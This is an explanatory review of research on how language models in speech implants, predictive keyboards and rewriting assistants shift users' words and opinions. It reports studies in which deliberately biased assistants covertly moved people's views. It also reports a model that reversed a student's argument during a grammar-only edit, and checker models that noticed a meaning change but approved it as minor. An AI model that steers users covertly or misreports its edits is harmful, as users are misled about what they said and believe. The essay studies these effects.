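The user usually recognises a mistake on seeing it, and an implant may be able to detect that recognition. Hou, Iacobacci and colleagues (2025), in *Error encoding in human speech motor cortex*, found that activity in the speech area of the brain changes when the wrong word appears. A speech implant could identify its own errors with up to 86% accuracy by decoding this activity. The pattern also differed between words that sounded wrong and words that meant the wrong thing.

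This evidence is valuable because it comes from the person who knows the intended message and arrives after the language model has finished. A large margin around "nurse" wouldn't stop the woman from reacting to it, but she has to look at the word and notice that it's wrong.

A detector with 86% accuracy would also raise many false alarms. Suppose 5 words in every 100 are wrong, and the detector is right 86% of the time for both correct and incorrect words. It would flag about 4 of the 5 errors, along with about 13 of the 95 correct words. That might be good enough to highlight doubtful words on a screen, but it would be a nuisance if the device stopped for each flagged word.

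### The cost of asking

Whether to ask depends on how long a question takes and how much harm an error would do. Suppose the woman needs 5 seconds to choose between two words and 60 seconds to correct a wrong one. If there is a 13% chance that "nurse" is wrong and the system prints it without asking, she will spend an average of 7.8 seconds on corrections, so a question saves time. If the chance is 1.6%, the average is about one second, and she would be better off without the question. This assumes she notices every error. An error she misses could do far more harm than a minute's delay.

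Harrell produced about 410 sentences on an average day of use, based on the totals that Card and colleagues report. If his device questioned a quarter of them, he would have about 100 questions to answer a day. This would take around eight minutes at 5 seconds each, but could take well over an hour and a half if each question led to a full correction.

Answering frequent questions takes time and could also tire Harrell. Tiredness affects how accurately his implant decodes his sentences, so the questions could lead to more questions. He answers by looking at buttons or moving a cursor, but Peracha and colleagues note that some people who need communication aids also lose control of their eye movements. Those people may be slow to answer even a yes-or-no question.

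Yang and colleagues argue that language assistance helps in practice by reducing the total effort of correcting the output. They also want systems to keep low-probability choices available for names, negations and unusual expressions. For example, a decoder could offer "can't" whenever the signal reasonably supports it, even if the prior strongly favours "can".

Withholding an answer can be dangerous too. A man who is choking needs his carer at once, and "help?" on the screen is more useful to him than a blank screen. He might want the decoder to print its best guess in an emergency, mark doubtful words in a chat, and wait for his approval before sending an email.

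## Do predictive keyboards and writing assistants change what people say?

A phone keyboard shows its guess before the word is written, so a typist who doesn't want it can keep typing. Harrell has to deal with a wrong word after it appears on his screen. The typist's signal is also much clearer than his.

Predictive text rarely overwrites a word in the way an implant can, because a suggestion changes the text only if the writer accepts it or reacts to it. The main exception is autocorrect, which may replace a word the writer has already typed. Still, people who write with suggestions often produce different texts from people who write without them.

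### One tap or five

A woman wants to call her colleague's plan "brave", but her keyboard suggests "great". Before she types the first letter, the keyboard has no evidence from her typing about which word she wants, only a prior based on the words before it. Typing "brave" takes five taps and accepting "great" takes one, so if the two words seem nearly as good to her, she may accept "great" to save the taps. Once she types "b", the keyboard drops "great" because it no longer fits, so the prior has the most influence while she is still deciding how to begin.

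*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) measured how word suggestions affect what people write. The researchers asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs on their phones and offered a bonus for the most specific and accurate captions. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and showed them for the remaining four only when the language model was fairly confident. The model was tiny by today's standards, was trained on other image captions, and could not see the photographs.

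The researchers needed a measure that also worked when the suggestions were off. They called a word predictable if the model would have listed it among its three suggestions before the writer typed the first letter. These are the average numbers of words per caption:

| Suggestions | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 |
| Always shown | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 |
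| Shown when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 |

Captions written with suggestions always visible had about 1.1 fewer unpredictable words than captions written without suggestions, with a margin of error from 0.7 to 1.6. They were also about 5% shorter.

Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations, both conjectures. A writer may replace a word, for instance by accepting "man" instead of typing "hitter", or she may skip one. Someone about to type "on a green tennis court" may see "tennis" suggested after "a", tap it and leave out "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where the model would have offered the word after the next one. The unpredictable words most at risk of being skipped included "red" and "white".

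The researchers knew what each person was describing, but not which words the person had planned to use. The averages show that suggestions influenced the captions, but not whether any particular writer who left out "green" had meant to include it, because nobody captioned the same photograph both with and without suggestions.

The participants preferred the suggestions. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they gave 206 votes to the one that always showed suggestions and 20 to the one that never did. They left typos in 24 captions with constant suggestions and in 73 without any. The fastest typists gained the least speed from the suggestions.

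Longer suggestions seem to have a stronger effect. In his doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that suggesting whole phrases made people's writing even more predictable than suggesting single words did.

### Reading instead of composing

A suggested sentence takes longer to read than a suggested word, and it can interrupt a writer who is still looking for her own. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 19 people to write a short opinion on whether social media is good for society. An assistant based on GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever a participant stopped typing for about two seconds. The researchers had told it to argue for one side so that its influence would be easier to see. Right after each session, they played it back to the participant and asked what he or she had been thinking.

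The suggestions appeared when writers paused, and writers often pause to work out what to say next. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. He tried typing fast enough to prevent suggestions from appearing.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment with a similar assistant. People who had the assistant took about 31% of their text from it, on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers estimate that writers spent at least 37 of those 110 seconds judging them.

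The interviews suggest that participants mostly judged suggestions by whether they agreed with them, which is a looser test than whether the suggestions matched what they had been about to say. A person might agree with a hundred sentences about social media and want to write only five of them. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

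That participant's account is the study's closest evidence of what someone originally meant to say, but it relies on memory. No participant wrote down a plan before seeing the assistant. Most participants felt in full control, since they could reject or edit anything.

### Topic and tone

A suggestion can steer a text even if the writer doesn't accept it. In the 1,291 writing sessions, people whose assistant favoured social media wrote more about making contacts around the world, while people whose assistant criticised it wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The assistants were randomly assigned, so they must have caused most of this difference.

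If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the finished essay were about four times as high, and the odds that the writer discussed it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. These figures are weaker evidence of influence because the assistant continues whatever is already on the page, so somebody who has begun to write about loneliness will see more suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal, but the interviews offer some support for an influence. Two participants disliked what the assistant proposed and wrote a rebuttal, so the suggested topic stayed in the essay with the opposite view.

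A model can pick up a slant from its training text, even though most writing tools aren't designed to have one. For *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos trained a phrase-prediction model on equal numbers of restaurant reviews at each rating from one star to five, but its suggestions still leaned positive. Raters compared suggested phrases with what reviewers had actually written at the start of 263 sentences, and judged the suggestion more positive in 164 cases. Single-word suggestions had no clear slant.

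They then asked 38 people to review four restaurants each. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two reviews and negative phrases for the other two. The researchers described the phrases as time-saving "shortcuts" so that participants wouldn't take them as hints about what to write. Raters scored the positive content of every sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative one. That gap is about three quarters of the difference that an extra star made.

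This experiment recorded people's opinions better than the caption study did, because participants rated each restaurant before they began to write. The ratings hardly differed between the two keyboards, so a difference in opinion can't explain the difference in tone. But a star rating determines little of what a review says. Someone who gives a restaurant four stars can honestly write about the excellent fish or the slow service, and the keyboard may have affected which one they mentioned.

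The study also had no condition without suggestions, so the positive keyboard may have raised the tone or the negative one may have lowered it. The amount of negative content was about the same with both, but this was a weak test because even the "negative" keyboard offered phrases that were slightly positive on average. Participants commented more favourably on the positive keyboard, though one said that the predictions sometimes seemed to be guiding the writing.

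### Christmas, sushi and Diwali

A model trained mostly on one culture's writing may suit some users better than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote four short texts in English: three about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Randomly chosen participants received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

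Participants accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw. That still came to about six per text, and the texts were short, so suggested wording made up 53% of what the Indian participants wrote and 42% of what the Americans wrote.

The researchers used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The difference is 0.44 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium.

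To find out which group's writing had moved towards the other's, Agarwal and colleagues also compared assisted writers from each country with unassisted writers from the other. Suggestions moved Indian texts towards unassisted American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American texts towards unassisted Indian ones by 0.12. The first shift was nearly twice as large, but both are small, and the paper doesn't test whether the difference between them could be due to chance. Its significance tests also treat every pair of texts as a separate observation, even though each text belongs to dozens of pairs, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

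A simpler check supports the main finding. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. On the leave requests alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Those emails had no reason to mention festivals or food, so the suggestions must have changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the drop, because errors fell by a similar amount in both countries.

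Obvious substitutions were much rarer, and the Indian participants usually ignored suggestions that were plainly wrong. The assistant's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Sushi appeared in three of the Indian participants' assisted texts and in none of their unassisted ones. Five of the 36 Indian participants with suggestions chose Christmas, almost the same share as the 3 out of 24 without. None of the Indian participants wrote about the first celebrity the assistant named.

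The change was harder to notice when the assistant's suggestions were about the right festival. One participant who wrote about Diwali without the assistant mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used it, wrote about family gatherings, gifts and a time of "happiness and warmth". Agarwal and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate a pattern, and the two writers may simply celebrate differently. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't know what the assisted writers would have written alone. If the assistant did lead the second writer to leave something out, the omission would have been hard to notice because there was no wrong word on the screen to correct.

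### An experiment that found no difference

Not every study finds an effect. In *The Unexpected Effects of Google Smart Compose on Open-Ended Writing Tasks*, Cummings, Le and colleagues gave people at the University of Mississippi 25 minutes to write an essay on whether luck or hard work matters more for success. The participants wrote in Google Docs, which can show Google's suggestions in grey text. Of the 114 usable essays, 55 were written with the suggestions on and 59 with them off.

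The two groups wrote almost the same amount, 586 words with suggestions and 596 without. Sentences averaged 21 words in both groups. Vocabulary variety, sentence complexity and readability didn't differ significantly. Robert Cummings concluded that "writing is not changing as much as we think", according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study Implications of Google Smart Compose*.

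The experiment's strengths include its use of a commercial product and a longer, more natural task than captioning a photograph. The researchers also hid their interest in the suggestions until the end, so participants had little reason to use them just to be helpful. In the caption study, by contrast, anyone who ignored the suggestions during practice got a message encouraging them to try again.

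But the essays varied so much in length that the study could easily have missed a modest effect. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the true difference could be anywhere from 83 fewer words with suggestions to 64 more. That range includes a 5% drop like the one in the captions, which would be only 30 words.

The measures also didn't cover the essays' content. An essay in favour of luck can have the same sentence length, vocabulary and reading level as one in favour of hard work. If the suggestions had persuaded half the writers to switch sides, these measures might not have changed. They also wouldn't have detected a writer replacing "brave" with "great". The researchers didn't record anyone's view before the task, so they couldn't have checked whether the suggestions had changed any individual writer's argument.

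Thai Le, who built the study's software, offered two possible reasons for the similarity. The suggestions may have been good enough to blend in, or people may have grown used to the machine's phrasing. If the second is right, the group without suggestions was not a clean comparison. Most participants said they used autocomplete frequently or very frequently, so it may already have influenced their writing before the study.

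### Asking a model to rewrite the whole text

A writer using a predictive keyboard decides whether to accept each suggested word or phrase as it appears. When she asks a chatbot to improve a finished letter, she gets back a whole new letter and has to compare the two line by line to find every change.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) first reports a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote alone, and 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and the rest used it to write much of the essay. Another language model classified each essay's position. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone.

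The trial can't establish that the model made people with opinions write neutral essays, though that is the obvious reading. Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but they chose how much to use it, and people with no strong view about money and happiness may be more willing to let a machine write the essay. The questionnaire beforehand asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI but not about money and happiness, so the heavy users' earlier views are unknown. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written alone.

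For the second part, the researchers used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each came with a first draft, an expert's feedback and the student's revision. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the drafts, then compared the results with the students' revisions. This is a much better test, because the first draft records what the student wrote before any model revised it. The student's revision also gives some idea of what they would have changed themselves.

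The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in embedding space, in many different directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, towards a region where no student's essay had been. This resembles overwriting, but embeddings respond to style as well as meaning. When making general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, so part of the shift may just reflect the loss of "I" and "we".

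### What happened when the request was only for grammar

The paper's summary says that models significantly alter the meaning of essays even when given expert feedback and asked to edit only the grammar. The results in the appendix are more mixed. Without feedback, the three models shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale. With feedback, Gemini shifted them by 0.033 and GPT-5-mini by 0.042, about three times as far.

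The feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that was also asked to fix the grammar had two conflicting tasks. Someone who pastes in a letter and asks for a grammar check gives the model no such feedback, and the average change in that situation was small.

The large shifts from "minimal" edits also need careful interpretation, because the instruction, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", asked for a rewrite. On a second embedding scale, without feedback, this instruction moved the essays by 0.24 with GPT-5-mini and 0.35 with Gemini, compared with about 0.05 and 0.04 for the grammar request.

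Even when the average change is small, an individual edit can be seriously wrong. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". When asked to edit for grammar, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's reason. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the reason now counts against the conclusion. The model also added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently, which may have come from the expert's feedback, but it is hard to see why feedback would have led to the reversal.

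Here we can identify a specific claim that a writer made and the model lost, which the comparisons between groups of writers did not allow. Abdulhai and colleagues say that such changes to the conclusion were frequent, but they give examples rather than a count. The students also did not see the edited versions, so we don't know how many would have caught the mistake.

The paper also compares peer reviews for a 2026 machine-learning conference, using submissions that had one review by a person and one that a detector attributed to a language model. The machine-written reviews scored submissions 4.43 on average, against 4.13 for the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. The comparison doesn't show whether a model changed any reviewer's verdict, because there is no record of what the people who turned in the machine-written reviews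 thought of the submissions.

### Would a second model notice?

A writer without time to compare two versions might ask another model whether the meaning is the same. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested four newer models as checkers, planting one change in each of 80 passages, such as "exactly 1.5 percent" in place of "roughly 1.5 percent". Each checker compared the original with a version with only that change, and then with a version in which Gemma 4 had also reworded everything except the changed sentence. In a third round, Kaliutau gave the checkers the reworded version again with a short list of things to look for, including certainty, frequency and negation.

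The table gives the share of changed passages that each checker wrongly approved:

| Checker | Only the planted change | Whole passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

All four checkers missed far more changes when the surrounding text had also been reworded. Sometimes a checker detected the change but approved the passage anyway. For example, DeepSeek rejected a passage in which "often" had become "always", but approved a reworded version with the same change, which it described as minor.

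The checklist helped a great deal, but it may make a checker too strict. With the list, GLM rejected 8 of 77 harmless versions that only added a heading. The study did not test how often a checker using the list would reject a faithful full rewrite.

Kaliutau planted the errors on purpose, so these percentages do not estimate how often rewrites go wrong. A smaller check gives a hint of that rate. Gemma's instructions were to reword the passages but keep every fact and qualification, yet a review of 24 of its rewrites found a possible change of meaning beyond the planted one in 20 of them. Readers may disagree about whether a paraphrase says quite the same thing. The passages were also written by language models, so Kaliutau knew exactly what each original said, but no person's intention could be lost.

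### Smaller edits

Much of the trouble with rewriting comes from receiving dozens of changes at once. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models asked to correct grammar, with no limit on their edits, routinely change the style as well as making the needed corrections. It compares them with a program designed to make as few edits as possible, which should leave more of the writer's wording alone but can't help someone who wants a whole letter to sound friendlier.

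Starting from a model's draft brings a different problem, because the model has to guess facts the writer hasn't given it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a language model's drafts to match their own style, and reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One person changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Zoom is a sensible guess for an unspecified video call, but only the writer could know it was wrong, and this writer read closely enough to fix it.

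Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) found in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* that language models tend to scatter connected changes across a text and noticeably alter its meaning, while human editors keep connected changes together and preserve the meaning. They trained a model to edit heated arguments more like a human would, to make them more suitable for discussion. It proposes changes one sentence at a time, and the writer can accept or reject each one without affecting the others. After several rounds of editing, the arguments were almost as appropriate as complete rewrites.

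With edits like these, the student who wrote about self-driving cars could have accepted a corrected comma and rejected the sentence that reversed the argument. But the student would still have had to read that sentence carefully enough to notice that it swapped "drawbacks" and "benefits".

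## If the user approves the words, were they what the user meant?

A student approves an edited essay by reading it and handing it in, and Harrell approves a decoded sentence by marking it as correct. Their approval seems to settle whether the words were what they meant, because they saw the words and nobody else knows better what they meant.

Approved words match the intended message if the user knows what they meant, notices where the words differ from it, is in a position to object, and has not been changed by the suggestion itself. The argument depends on all four premises, because if any of them is false, a person can sincerely approve words that don't match what they meant.

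The woman who meant to call her colleague's plan "brave" accepted "great" instead. Perhaps she hadn't really settled on a word, or she skimmed the line before sending it. She may have seen the difference but been in a hurry. Or she may have read "great" and come to think the plan was great. The email is the same in every case, so we can't tell from her approval which happened.

### Knowing what was meant, and noticing the difference

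A person trying to pronounce "purse" knows which word she wants, but writers are often less sure what they want to say. One participant interviewed by Bhat and colleagues accepted points that they agreed with but "hadn't actually thought of at the time". Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant, so on those topics there was no earlier intention to compare the text with.

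Asking people afterwards may not reveal what they used to think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. The researchers waited until the end to ask what each person had believed before starting, because stating an opinion beforehand might have committed people to it. These recollections differed slightly depending on which writing assistant the person had used, by 14% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary.

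Writers do notice single words in a suggestion. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms. But two others at first read every suggestion, then after a few sentences began accepting them with the Tab key without reading to the end. In a log of the session, their approval looks the same as that of someone who weighed every word.

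A slant is harder to notice than a wrong word, because each sentence may be acceptable on its own. Jakesch and colleagues set their assistants to argue for one side. Only 10% of participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant shared their view, compared with 30% when it opposed their view. If users check only whether they agree with the text, they will approve a one-sided selection of things they already believe.

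A writer also can't see how the text will come across to readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) defines distortion by what readers conclude about the writer and her opinions. By that definition, she could approve every word of a letter and still give a false impression of what she thinks.

### The price of objecting

Suppose a woman types with her eyes at ten words a minute. A friend invites her to a concert, and she wants to reply, "Yes, if we can sit near the door this time." Typing that would take her a minute. Her device suggests "Yes, I'd love to!", which she can select in three seconds. She picks it, knowing that it leaves out her condition. Her approval shows only that she didn't think the condition was worth making her friend wait another minute.

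Harrell faces a similar choice when he can say a sentence in about 11 seconds but may need a minute to correct it. People who type easily are also under some pressure. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, raters scored each sentence from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good). Posts written in less than 160 seconds leaned 0.38 points towards the assistant's side, compared with 0.20 for posts that took four to six minutes. Haste may have led people to accept more suggestions, but accepting suggestions also makes writing faster, so the comparison can't show which effect explains the difference. The slower writers had ample time and were still affected.

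People who use AAC, the tools for those who can't rely on speech, have described this trade-off. In the surveys that Sankaran and colleagues cite, most potential users of brain–computer interfaces wanted to hold a normal conversation, and they prioritized speed, reliability and ease of use. In 2023 Stephanie Valencia and colleagues had 12 AAC users try phrases that a language model generated to help them extend short replies, answer questions about themselves and ask for help. The participants thought the phrases could save time and effort, but they wanted the wording to reflect their own style and preferences.

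SpeakFaster, a system Shanqing Cai and colleagues described in 2024, saves even more typing. The user enters mainly the first letter of each word, and a language model uses the conversation so far to propose full sentences. Two people with ALS who typed by eye gaze wrote 29% to 60% faster with it than with their usual method. But the initials "I a h" fit "I am here", "I am hungry" and "I am humiliated", and the last is the least likely to appear among the options. The user can still get it by spelling out more of a word, but that takes more typing than the ordinary messages do.

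Some AAC users are willing to give up some control for speed when timing matters most, as it does in humour, because a joke told a minute late has usually failed. Tobias Weinberg, who uses AAC himself, and his colleagues found this in a 2025 study, in which they interviewed seven AAC users about humour and had five try out interfaces for making jokes during a conversation. If the user wanted to make a friend laugh, a slightly different joke told in time may be closer to what they wanted than their exact words told too late.

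These tools are partly meant to let people approve a message with little effort. Someone who must compose every sentence from scratch may stay silent for much of a conversation, and what they meant to say is then lost too. The problem is treating a quick "good enough" as evidence that the words were right.

### When the suggestion changes the writer

The last premise is the hardest for users to check themselves. Jakesch and colleagues tested it by randomly giving participants an assistant that favoured social media, one that criticised it, or none. Participants with either assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for that assistant's view.

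The participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small. Most participants didn't think the assistant had affected their argument.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the study did not record what each person thought beforehand. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that study, recorded participants' prior views in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in Science Advances in March 2026. The paper's two experiments had 2,582 participants in all, and Dolan (2026) gives the main results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about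 important topics*.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without the assistant. On a five-point scale, the people who had used the assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position than those who had written alone. The assistant also moved opinions more than the list did, so the arguments can't explain the whole effect.

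About 30% of the people who were shown suggestions accepted none of them, yet their opinions shifted too. This is a problem for the argument from approval, because these people wrote every word themselves and so had every reason to approve the result. They weren't a random group, but that probably doesn't explain the shift. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with their assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who refused the pro-testing suggestions had probably been less keen on testing to begin with, which would make the shift look smaller than it was.

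In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave the researchers their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant types "In my view" and the assistant adds that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Those three words contain no evidence of the writer's view, so the suggestion comes entirely from the system's prior, which the researchers had chosen.

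Only the people who received suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's. Telling participants about the bias, either before or immediately after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. About three quarters of the people who received suggestions had called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

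These results don't show how much ordinary writing tools change opinions. The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong bias, and one with a weaker or more mixed slant might have much less effect. They also measured opinions soon after the writing, so nobody knows whether the shifts last for weeks or grow with repeated use. The experiments don't identify the cause either. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, infer their opinions from it, or have one side's arguments fresh in mind.

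A change of opinion is visible only if the earlier opinion was recorded. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy before they saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. If the researchers had shown the AI's answer first and only asked participants to approve it, many of those changes would have looked like ordinary agreement.

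### Approving a text, owning it and answering for it

People sometimes approve a text that doesn't feel like theirs. Researchers call the feeling that something is "mine" psychological ownership, which *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) distinguishes from legal ownership. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues asked 30 people to each produce four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one themselves, edited up to 30 words of an AI-written one, chose one from three, and accepted one unchanged. Then they uploaded each card to a website and filled in the author's name.

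The participants felt that the card they had written belonged to them and that the other three belonged more to the AI. Yet for each of the three AI methods, only six or seven of the 30 participants listed the AI as an author. Choosing from three cards did not detectably increase their sense of control compared with being given one. Choosing from a decoder's list of candidate sentences may likewise not feel like much of a choice.

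However, the gap between whose work people felt the text was and whose name they put on it depended heavily on the form. In the first experiment, the author field was blank. In a second, 96 people chose from a list of possible authors that included "AI", and 71 credited it. The other 25 still left it out, so the effect persisted, but much of the original gap may have arisen because people didn't realize they could name the AI. No other team seems to have repeated the experiment directly. The trip was also imaginary, so participants had no real message that the card could have failed to convey.

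In a later study, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), people felt more ownership of AI-written stories when they wrote longer prompts. A longer prompt also gives the model more information about what the person wants, so the text might match their meaning more closely, but the feeling of ownership can't prove that it does.

Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. People tended to disown work they had only approved. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Only 52 people completed the survey, and most of the sample were well educated and heavy users of AI, so the survey is more useful for identifying possible reasons people disown work than for estimating how common those reasons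 are.

Needing the AI did not stop people from feeling that the work was theirs. When asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42% said "definitely yes" for the task they felt was theirs, compared with 63% for the one they didn't. Some respondents felt strong ownership of illustrated books that they could not have drawn themselves. People with implants depend on a machine for every spoken sentence, but by these accounts, that needn't make the words any less theirs, as long as they lead.

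Approval settles fairly well who has to answer for the words. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Owning what one did not make*, give the example of a manager who approves an email that a secretary drafted. The manager is responsible for sending it. The same goes for someone who approves a chatbot's letter without feeling that she wrote it. If the letter insults a client, "the AI wrote it" is a poor excuse. But the client still can't tell from her approval whether she meant the insult.

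### Facilitated communication

Facilitated communication is a well-documented case of sincere people being wrong about whose words they were reading. In this method, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who points at letters or types. Rosemary Crossley developed it in Australia in the 1970s, and Douglas Biklen, a professor at Syracuse University, brought it to the United States around 1990. Parents whose autistic children had hardly spoken began to receive whole sentences, some remarkably fluent. Some of the typed messages accused relatives of sexual abuse, and authorities separated families because of them.

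The helpers believed that they were only steadying a hand. In ordinary use nobody could tell whose answer it was, because the helper and the user had usually heard the same question and either could have answered it correctly. Researchers therefore gave the two people different information. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 autistic people and nine helpers in New York State by showing each member of a pair a picture that the other couldn't see. The two pictures sometimes showed the same object and sometimes showed different ones.

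The typed label should match the picture its author saw, whether the author is the user or the helper. When the pictures differed, the only correct labels were for pictures the helpers had seen. Supporters of the method objected that tests make people anxious and that users may have trouble finding words. Anxiety could explain a blank page or a wrong word, but not how a person typed the name of an object that only the helper had seen.

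Helpers also had to accept the test's result, and some found it devastating. Janyce Boynton, who had facilitated abuse allegations in Maine, failed such a test, stopped using the method and later campaigned against it. In a 2003 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, volunteers tried to sense answers in the fingers of a partner who, unknown to them, couldn't hear the questions. They answered most easy questions correctly but still gave the partner part of the credit. People can evidently produce an answer without recognising it as their own. Since 2018, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association has held that nobody should use facilitated communication.

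Like the helper, a decoder with a strong prior stands between a person and a listener and can supply a fluent message that the person never attempted. The resemblance is closest in the EEG systems that scored as well on noise as on recordings of people reading.

The comparison with a human helper fails for a good speech implant. In a copy task, Harrell can see the prompt but the language model has no access to it, so the task already tests whether the words are his, and his implant passes easily. Researchers can also rerun the same recording without the language model, which nobody can do with a human helper.

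The older test also addressed a simpler question, because the helper turned out to have supplied the whole message. A decoder combines the user's signal with prior expectations about what the user is likely to say, so high average accuracy when users copy set sentences doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence is what they meant when they choose their own words.

Facilitated communication also shows that approval is worthless when the helper who produced the words also controls the user's answer. A parent could ask, "Did you really write this?", and the helper's hand would guide the answer to "yes". Harrell gives his ratings by looking at buttons or moving a cursor, so the language model that wrote the sentence doesn't also produce his rating of it. If a device used the same strong prior to decode the user's "yes", it could report approval of a sentence the user didn't mean.

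### How much control should the user of an implant have?

One recommendation from Sankaran and colleagues would guard against that problem, though they don't discuss facilitated communication. They propose that users control the device with a signal that is easy to detect and distinct from speech, such as an attempted hand movement. The user could make this movement to approve a high-stakes message, open a correction menu or stop the decoding.

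They define agency as the ability to write and send messages that carry out one's intentions, and they judge a language model by whether it helps with that. They would also let users decide how much weight the model has and how closely it adapts to their past conversations. This is a sensible way to respect differences between people, though being able to adjust the weight is less useful than it sounds. The woman who loses every "purse" could turn the weight down, but then a quarter of her words would be wrong. She would also first have to realise that the problem came from the language model rather than a poor signal.

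Approval is even less useful when an implant speaks immediately, because the user can correct a word only after the listener has heard it. The listener may take silence as agreement when the user is only tired or has decided that the mistake isn't worth correcting.

In 2019, Stephen Rainey and colleagues set out a stricter view of control. They distinguished voluntary speech from authentic speech, which represents the speaker. An implant that reveals a private thought produces authentic speech that the user didn't choose. A device can also change the meaning of what a user chose to say. A user who approves a sentence sends it voluntarily, but the sentence may still not represent them.

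Maslen and Rainey compared speech implants with implants that move a robotic arm. Someone who wants a cup of coffee mostly cares that the hand reaches the cup, so the software can work out the path. Wording matters more in speech than the path does in reaching, because how a person says something is part of what they express. "I'd rather not" and "no way" can both turn down an invitation, but "no way" is ruder. Maslen and Rainey therefore thought developers might have to give up some speed to leave the user in charge of the wording.

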